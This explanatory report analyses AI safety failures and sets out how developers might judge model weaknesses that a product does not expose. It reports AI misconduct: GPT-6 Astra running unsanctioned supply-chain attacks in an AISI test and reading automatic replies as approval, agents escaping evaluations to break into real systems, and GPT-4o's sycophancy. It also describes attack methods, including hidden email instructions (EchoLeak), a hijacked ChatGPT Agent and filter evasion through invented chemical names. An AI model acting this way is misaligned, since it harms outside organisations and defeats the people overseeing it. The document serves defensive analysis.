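In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a test of long conversations. The company wrote the test, trained the models and judged the results, though clinicians who worked with it provided a partial check. On difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. By the launch of GPT-5.3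 Instant, OpenAI was also testing its models in simulated extended conversations where, unlike with fixed prompts, each message can respond to what the model has just written.

A model that stays reliable throughout a conversation may still lack information from an earlier one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. They could help ChatGPT recognize the risk in a message or image that looks harmless by itself. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries increased safe responses by 39% across several conversations about suicide and self-harm. Other changes increased them by 50% within a single long conversation. The company gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a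 rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

### Image editing in Grok

Grok could also edit photographs of real people. In December 2025 and January 2026, users used it to produce sexualised images of women and children, which led to protests in many countries. It is unclear what xAI tested before releasing the feature, and the company publicly discussed restrictions rather than causes.

xAI first limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. The German broadcaster DW explained that this was meant to stop anonymous abuse. It made users easier to identify but didn't limit what a subscriber could request. On 14 January, the company said it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). It also blocked users from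 generating such images in places where they are illegal.

The company had to refuse all such edits, including those that people wanted of themselves, as Narayanan and Kapoor's point about consent implies. The block by country depended on the application, which can estimate a user's location.

The announcement didn't prove that the repair worked. The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that people could still make the images, and TechSpot mentioned reports that the restriction was easy to get around. The announcement also covered only Grok on X, so it didn't show what the same model would produce through another product.

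### Sorting the failures by layer

An application can fail in its model weights, its instructions, the data it reads, its interface (including the features it offers users) or its monitoring. The table shows which of these layers each failure seems to have started in.

| Case | Layer | Repair | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Weights | New system prompt, then the previous weights | OpenAI's early assessment |
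| Grok's extremist posts | Instructions | Old instructions and code removed | xAI's account, unconfirmed |
| EchoLeak | Data | Changes on Microsoft's servers, not described | Aim's findings, and Microsoft's acceptance of the flaw |
| Long conversations with ChatGPT | Weights and monitoring | Retraining, routing to other models, parental controls, notes on earlier conversations | OpenAI's admission of a general weakness; its role in Raine's death is disputed |
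| Grok's image editing | Interface | Limits on who could edit images and what they could request | Inferred from the repair |

The last row is the least certain, because companies don't always fix a failure where it began. OpenAI first reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing the instructions, although the fault was in the weights. xAI restricted the product, but it might also have trained the image model to refuse such edits. It may have chosen that repair because it was quick or convenient, so the repair only suggests what went wrong.

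Some layers of an AI application are also much faster to repair than others. OpenAI could edit a system prompt in one night, and it could replace GPT-4o's weights in about a day because it still had a good earlier version. When safeguards weakened in long conversations, it had no earlier version without the problem and had to train a new one. A developer that keeps its previously deployed version available can therefore recover quickly from a bad update, but not from a weakness that all its versions share.

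Monitoring belongs in more than one row of the table. If the complaint is accurate, it failed to protect Raine, but it also revealed GPT-4o's flattery within two days, after pre-release tests had missed it.

### What a case report can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a particular path to failure exists. EchoLeak showed that hidden instructions in an email could get past a commercial product's protections. Until then, a company could have argued that such attacks worked only in the laboratory. A case can also reveal combinations that nobody had thought to test, such as several changes to GPT-4o's training that each looked harmless.

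Case reports don't show how often failures happen, because they include no count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. OpenAI's figures illustrate the problem. The company estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had put the number of weekly users that spring at 500 million. These figures imply about 750,000 such people each week. A single lawsuit would be consistent with ChatGPT failing one in a thousand of them, which is 750 people a week, or one in a hundred thousand, which is seven or eight.

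Case reports also cannot show how many failures the safeguards prevented. If Copilot's filters had stopped a thousand malicious emails before Aim found one that worked, those thousand would not have made the news. A collection of incidents makes safeguards look worse than they are because it includes only the times they failed.

The number of cases in each layer is also a poor guide to where failures are most common, because some failures are more likely to become known than others. Grok posts in public, where thousands of people can notice an offensive reply within minutes. Raine's conversations were private and became known through a lawsuit, and specialists needed three months to find EchoLeak. Suppose one in ten serious failures in public replies becomes known, but only one in ten thousand in private conversations. Equal numbers of reported cases would then mean a thousand times as many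 failures in private conversations.

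## How to judge a model vulnerability that a product does not expose

Testers sometimes find a weakness in a model that nobody can reach through the product, and the developer has to decide whether it is worth repairing. An exposed vulnerability is a weakness that someone can reach through a given product as it is currently configured. The same weakness can therefore be exposed in one product but not in another, and changing a product can change whether it is exposed there.

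Software companies have made similar decisions for years, because most programs include code that other people wrote. A flaw in a popular library may be in thousands of products, many of which never run the faulty code.

### How software suppliers rule out a flaw

A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement is a notice, usually from a supplier, of whether a known flaw affects a particular version of a product. The status can be "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". *VEX Use Cases* (2022), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a company whose product includes Log4j, a common logging library with a notorious flaw. The company declares version 4.2 of its product "not affected" because it removed the faulty code before shipping. Its customers can then spend their time on flaws that do affect them.

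CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) lists five reasons a supplier may give for declaring a product "not affected" by a vulnerability. CISA wrote them for ordinary software. The last column of the table extends them to AI models, which CISA did not do.

| Accepted reason | Example in ordinary software | Does it carry over to models? |
|---|---|---|
| The component is not in the product | A product contains no Java code, so the Log4j flaw cannot affect it | Yes, if the product uses a different model |
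| The component lacks the faulty code | The compiler removed the faulty function | Rarely, because a developer can seldom cut a weakness out of the weights |
| The product never runs the faulty code | A program uses the encryption library OpenSSL only for random numbers and never calls the function with the Heartbleed flaw | For separable parts, such as the one that processes images |
| An attacker cannot control the faulty code | The network ports that an attack needs are closed, and users cannot open them | Only if no outsider can influence what the model reads |
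| Built-in protections prevent the attack | A firewall that users cannot change blocks the ports | For some fixed rules about actions, but seldom for filters |

The documentation for DevGuard, a tool for managing such statements, advises suppliers to check the reasons in order, because the earlier ones are stronger claims and easier to verify. If none applies, the supplier must fix the flaw or accept the risk.

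The strong reasons for dismissing a vulnerability are often unavailable for models. A program may never call the faulty function in a library, but a chatbot uses the same weights to answer questions about recipes and nerve agents, so its builder can't point to a faulty part that never runs. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A supplier could therefore claim that the released model lacks the knowledge, but might not be able to claim the same of a version that a customer has fine-tuned.

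That leaves many developers relying on built-in protections. CISA accepts such a protection only if attackers can't subvert it, users can't switch it off, and it completely prevents exploitation by known methods. A filter that stops 95% of known attacks therefore doesn't qualify. The mail assistant's rule against sending mail to addresses outside the supplier list might qualify, but only against the theft of messages by email to a stranger, because code enforces the rule whatever the model writes.

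VEX also omits much of what a developer needs to know. According to the documentation for the security tool DefectDojo, a VEX statement has no severity rating because it describes whether someone can exploit a flaw, not how much damage would follow. Exploitability can also depend on who is attacking. Alrich (2023), a member of the working group that wrote the guidance, asked how a supplier could serve both the Mayo Clinic and his local dry cleaner, which he guessed was not a priority target for Russia. He answered that the supplier should give its justification, so that the hospital can reject one that would satisfy the dry cleaner.

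Suppliers aren't obliged to give customers that information. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) describes issuing a statement as a business decision for most suppliers. CISA has also archived the list of reasons, and it warns that archived material may no longer reflect current policy.

The guidance also excludes attacks that chain several flaws together where these involve future or unknown risks. This exclusion is risky for AI agents, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought that the product's other protections prevented attackers from exploiting either flaw. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the chain worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled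 the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. A verdict of "not affected" would have been wrong, even though CAISI had good reasons for its first impression.

### Six questions about a weakness

A procedure for models has to include what VEX leaves out. When testers find a weakness, the developer can ask:

1. Can the input that triggers it reach the model through this product?
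2. If a safeguard stops the attack, has someone who knows that safeguard tried to get around it?
3. How much harm would follow if the safeguard failed?
4. By what other routes can people reach the same weights?
5. What change would expose the weakness?
6. Who must be told?

A sensible first step is to check whether the input that triggers the vulnerability can reach the model. If it clearly cannot, the vulnerability does not affect that product, and there is no need to estimate probabilities. This check has to cover everything the model reads, including content the user did not type. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify attackers by their access. Some can only send prompts, some control web pages or emails that the application later retrieves, and others can supply fine-tuning data or change settings from inside the company. Someone who can send an email may be able to exploit a weakness that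 someone limited to prompts cannot. Testers should also send the input straight to the server, since an app without an upload button may still have a server that accepts images.

If the input can reach the model, the developer depends on a safeguard, and testing it only with old attacks doesn't show how well it works. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government summary of two years of AISI's tests, testers could bypass every system in some way, but the time they took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. A useful record therefore includes how long skilled attackers took, what they knew and whether their method worked again on other requests. Developers shouldn't assume that attacks will keep taking hours, because in February 2026 AISI published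 an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a product has two safeguards, the developer should test them together, since they may miss the same attacks.

The more harm a failure could cause, the smaller the remaining chance of it needs to be. That harm depends partly on what the application can do. As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note, the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The harm also depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere. In mid-2026, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A jailbreak therefore matters less if an open-weight model would give the same help than if it unlocks abilities only the newest models have.

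The other routes matter because a product's filter protects only that product, and the weakness remains in the model wherever it is used. People may reach the model through the developer's API, a cloud host, a fine-tuning service or a published copy of the weights. The company's own staff and agents also use it, often before any customer does, and the next product will probably run on it. A developer that checks only its consumer chatbot may conclude that a weakness is harmless while an API customer is already exposed to it.

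A developer who judges a vulnerability unexposed should write down which changes could expose it, such as a new type of input, a new tool or a replacement filter. Otherwise the people who later make such a change may not know that anyone relied on its absence. An automated test works better than a note because it runs even if nobody remembers the reason for it. A firm that rents its model has a harder task, since the supplier may change the model without telling it.

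People who run the weights without the safeguard most need to know about the flaw, since they are already exposed and may be unaware of it. They should get enough detail to protect themselves before the public gets enough to repeat the attack. If the flaw is likely to affect other companies' models, those companies need to know too.

Depending on the answers, the developer can do one or more of five things: record the weakness and the change that would expose it, watch the logs for attempts to exploit it, block the attack with a safeguard, retrain the model, or notify others who have to act. Recording is enough only when the weakness cannot be reached by any route.

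### A weakness in image input

Suppose a developer runs a homework helper that accepts only typed questions, and also sells the underlying model through an API that accepts images. Its testers find that the model follows 60 of 100 harmful requests when the words appear in a picture, compared with 3 of 100 when the testers type the same words.

The testers first send pictures directly to the homework helper's server, which rejects them all. They then check for indirect routes. Students can paste a link to a web page, but the application extracts only the text. So far, there is good evidence that the product never runs the faulty code, because the part of the model that converts images into a form the rest can process stays idle.

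But the fault might lie in the shared weights, and images might only be the first way anyone found to trigger it. The testers therefore type the requests in unusual layouts, including letters drawn with punctuation marks. The model answers 4 of 100, almost the same as with plain typing. This makes it more plausible that the weakness depends on images, though it doesn't prove that typed text can never trigger it.

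The homework helper currently needs no safeguard against this attack, so an adaptive attacker has none to defeat. The possible harm is moderate because the requests concern fraud and burglary, and most of the answers are easy to find elsewhere. If the developer used the weights for nothing else, it could record the weakness and wait until the next scheduled training run to fix it.

The API changes the decision because its customers can already send images, and some have built public products that pass on any picture a user uploads. The weakness is fully exposed in those products, where attacks succeed 60% of the time unless the customer has added its own filter. The homework helper will also be exposed once students can photograph their worksheets, a feature the product team plans to add in the spring.

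For the homework helper, the developer records the weakness and adds an automated test that stops a release if the server accepts an image. For the API, it blocks the attack by extracting the words from each picture and running them through the existing text filter. It notifies API customers and cloud hosts, since a host may not run that filter. It also retrains the model on harmful requests in images and will launch photo uploads only if the model passes a retest. The filter alone isn't enough for that launch because it won't catch a request that a picture conveys without words.

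### Chemistry answers behind an output filter

In another invented case, a chatbot's underlying model gives dangerous instructions about toxic chemicals when someone words the question as a safety exercise. The model gives a dangerous answer to 90 of 100 such prompts. The chatbot's output filter blocks 88 of those answers, and no other safeguard blocks the other two.

The developer can't call this weakness unexposed. Anyone can type the question and the model will write the answer, which only the filter prevents the user from reading. Under CISA's definition, the filter would have to stop every known attack, and it misses two in the test set. The developer therefore has to estimate how often it will fail in use. A simple estimate of the number of dangerous answers that reach users each month is

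R = N × a × m

N is the number of attempts per month, a is the share of attempts that get a dangerous answer from the model, and m is the share of those answers that the filter misses. Testers must measure m only on dangerous answers that the model actually gives.

Suppose account records suggest 50 serious attempts a month. The test results then give R = 50 × 0.9 × (2/90) = 1, or one dangerous answer a month. But this assumes that attackers will use the same kinds of prompts as the testers. The developer therefore hires chemists and security specialists to defeat the filter and explains to them how it works. After 30 hours, one of them finds that the model will replace the names of chemicals with invented words that the user can translate back. The filter misses 80% of these answers. If every attacker used this method, and the model answered as readily as before, R would rise to 50 × 0.9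 × 0.8 = 36.

So the same filter lets through either one dangerous answer a month or 36, depending on whether attackers know the method. The true figure would also depend on how quickly the developer noticed and blocked the method. If that took three days after the method became public, about 3.6 dangerous answers would get out. Some would contain mistakes, and some would go to people who were only curious. Nobody can convert the count into expected injuries with much confidence, but a single accurate answer could do great harm if it reached someone able to use it.

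API customers can also leave the filter out, and so can a cloud company that hosts the model. Without it, the prompts from the original test still work 90% of the time. This is a strong reason to change the model itself, because improving the chatbot's filter wouldn't protect applications that don't use it.

The developer decides to block the invented-word method immediately, using a classifier that reads the question and answer together, and to watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger it. It notifies the cloud host and tells API customers that the filter is now required unless the developer has vetted their work. It also retrains the model, despite the expense. The first retrained version refuses 8% of students' harmless chemistry questions, up from 2%. With 200,000 such questions a month, that would mean 12,000 more refusals, so the developer rejects this version. A second version refuses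 3%, and the developer releases it after the specialists attack the complete application again. The developer records the new estimate of R, along with the attackers' hours and methods, because the old figures no longer describe the application.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

If the developer in the chemistry case had tested only the finished chatbot, it would have missed the 90%, seen two dangerous answers in 100, and might have thought the model itself was nearly safe. Testing with safeguards off shows how much depends on the filter and what to expect on routes without it. It can also reveal that a new version of the model has become worse, which a filter that blocks everything would hide.

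Government testers also measure a model's abilities separately from its safeguards. OpenAI says AISI disabled the model's cyber classifiers in one cyber evaluation to measure its underlying capability. AISI tested GPT-5.5's abilities and OpenAI's safeguards separately, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI stressed that such results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from the model.

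### What AISI found with Astra's filters off

AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra illustrates how to read such a result. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model would break the rules of a security exercise. They told it to break into a particular simulated computer and listed the networks it was allowed to attack. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In the main tests, the model began with a summary of many hours of failed attempts. Other language models simulated the computers, websites and people it dealt with, so nothing it did affected the real world.

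A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target uses. In a typical severe case, Astra found that the target ran an open-source program and tried to hide malicious code in it. It created a false identity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and submitted its changes to the program's maintainer. Sometimes it first made harmless contributions to win trust. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra reached the stage of delivering malicious code in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. These figures include attempts that the simulated maintainer rejected.

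The result is strong evidence that Astra can choose and carry out such an attack without any suggestion from the user, but much weaker evidence of how often it would do so. Souly and colleagues generated their scenarios with guidance on what was likely to provoke the behaviour, so the runs are not a sample of ordinary work. Some runs also ended while Astra was still struggling to create an account, so the rate might have been higher with more time.

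Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation may also explain part of the increase. It sometimes gave the artificial setting as a reason for going ahead, and did so more often than the older models. Souly and colleagues still find the behaviour concerning. In some runs, Astra attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. It also found false evidence of a simulation, for instance by miscounting a 64-character code as 63 and concluding that the code was artificial.

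In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, Astra delivered malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. Souly and colleagues then added one sentence to the user's message, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and Astra delivered malicious code in 4 of 49 runs. The model's weights were the same, so a builder can greatly reduce the risk by writing clearer limits, but 8% is still far too high for an agent with real internet access.

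The software's automatic replies may also have made matters worse. In 82% of runs in those scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action. The software always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval. Such automatic replies are common in tests of agents. A product that paused until a person answered would let that person refuse, but Astra also attacked in some runs without asking anyone.

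These figures don't measure the public product's attack rate. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's cyber safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but they didn't run the scenarios with the safeguards on. The public product's rate might be close to zero, or the classifiers might miss an attack whose steps look like ordinary programming. Finding out would require running the same test with the safeguards on.

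OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. This finding and AISI's result could both be true, though they seem to conflict, because an agent that behaves well when booking travel may still break the rules after twenty hours of failure at a hacking contest. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

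AISI published a harder test in December 2026. It put models in a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research section in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The safeguards were off again, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways the test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was disabled, and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI had intended.

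OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a fair point about what a customer can do today, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was still right to tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments. OpenAI's safeguards protect those organisations only from people who use OpenAI's products, and open-weight models have been matching the abilities of closed ones within months. AISI warns that this pattern doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability, so organisations may have more time than the pattern suggests.

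### Where the product's safeguards are absent

AI companies also run models outside their products, such as in evaluations. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents were not running in ChatGPT, so its safeguards could not have prevented the breach. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during its own evaluations, because an outside test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

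AISI had a similar incident. It had given agents live internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the cyber classifiers. Its incident report describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, two of the 19 events that investigators identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

Testing a model with its safeguards off is also a use of the model, so the test needs its own protections. Testers can remove the filter that would hide the behaviour they want to measure and still keep the agent away from the real internet, as Souly and colleagues did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* requires protections during development as well as before release, and OpenAI wants them to cover both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. A developer listing the routes to a model's weights should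 include its own laboratory, with the safeguards that apply there rather than those in the product.

Developers have the least control over a model when they publish its weights. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it called the accompanying document a model card instead of a system card, because other people would build the systems. In the card, OpenAI warned that attackers could fine-tune the models to remove refusals, and that it could neither add protections afterwards nor revoke access. It also said that companies may need to add safeguards to match those in its own products. An application built without those safeguards is less safe than ChatGPT, even if its model refuses as often as ChatGPT's.

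The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI found the safety measures of leading open-weight models largely ineffective against cyber requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to help take a program apart to see how it worked, but repeating the request got around the refusal. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost $1.19 to run with this model and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with DeepSeek. The developer of an open-weight model can't justify leaving a weakness unrepaired by pointing to the filter in its own chatbot.

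### Reporting flaws that cross product boundaries

Outsiders often find weaknesses, but companies' reward schemes don't always cover those in the model. Google's programme for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks that make a product do something harmful, such as sending a user's private data to a stranger. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text and asks people to report those through the product's feedback form. When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it excluded harmful model responses, saying they aren't separate bugs that engineers can fix one at a time. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 in a separate contest for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. Anthropic has also paid for universal jailbreaks against its classifiers.

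Google's and OpenAI's exclusions make some sense. Anyone can produce thousands of slightly different prompts that get a rude or forbidden answer, and paying for each would overwhelm the people who fix security flaws. But a weakness like the one in the image case fits neither category. It causes no unauthorised action in the homework helper and isn't a universal jailbreak for weapons questions, yet it affects every customer who accepts pictures.

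Longpre and colleagues propose in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that researchers use standard reports to describe a flaw and the systems it affects, and that companies offer legal protection to those who investigate in good faith. They also call for a shared channel to pass reports to every company likely to be affected, because an attack on one model often works on others. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far methods for disclosing software flaws could help with AI safeguards.

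A software supplier can often fix an ordinary bug and send customers an update. If the weakness is in a model's weights, some companies may need months to retrain, and copies that people have already downloaded will stay vulnerable. Sharing a report of such a weakness therefore carries an extra risk, because a working prompt could help an attacker if it leaked. Recipients would still need to know which inputs to block, so it would be reasonable to share the general method widely and the exact prompts only with companies that have a plan for using them.

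The EU's AI Act also separates a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components, such as a user interface. A company that supplies a general-purpose model must document the model's abilities and limits for those who build on it. If the Act classes the model as posing a systemic risk, the company must also test it with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The supplier of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, has separate duties, including managing the risks of the finished system. A company that supplies both can't meet its duties for the model just by showing that its own application is safe.

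### Repairing the model or the product

Some developers would repair a serious weakness in the model even if no product exposed it. The best argument for this is that changing the weights protects every route to the model, including products that nobody has planned yet. It also protects against the developer's own mistakes. Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were judged harmless because of other protections, but CAISI's attack used a third weakness to defeat those protections. Fixing either flaw would have stopped that particular attack, even if the other protections failed.

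Others would make the repair wherever it has the fewest drawbacks for users. A developer can deploy a filter within hours and apply it only to the product that needs it, whereas retraining takes longer and changes the model's behaviour for everyone, sometimes in ways nobody intended. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, came from training changes that had each looked beneficial. A repair to the weights may also disappear when a customer fine-tunes the model. On this view, a weakness that the homework helper doesn't expose is not a good enough reason to make every customer's model more cautious about images.

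The disagreement is partly about timing. A developer can block an attack now and retrain the model later, as it does in both invented cases. It is harder to decide whether to retrain at all when the safeguard seems to work. That decision should depend on how many routes lack the safeguard and how bad a single failure would be. If the developer controls every route and the harm is moderate, a block in the product is enough until the next planned training run. If attackers could cause mass casualties, the developer should repair the model before release. It should do the same if it is about to publish the weights, because it can't add a filter later for people who download them.

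Side effects can still rule out a particular repair. The developer in the chemistry case wanted the model repaired but was right to reject the version that refused 8% of harmless questions. It could wait for a better version because the filter was in place and its staff were watching the accounts. A company that had already published the weights would not have had that time.
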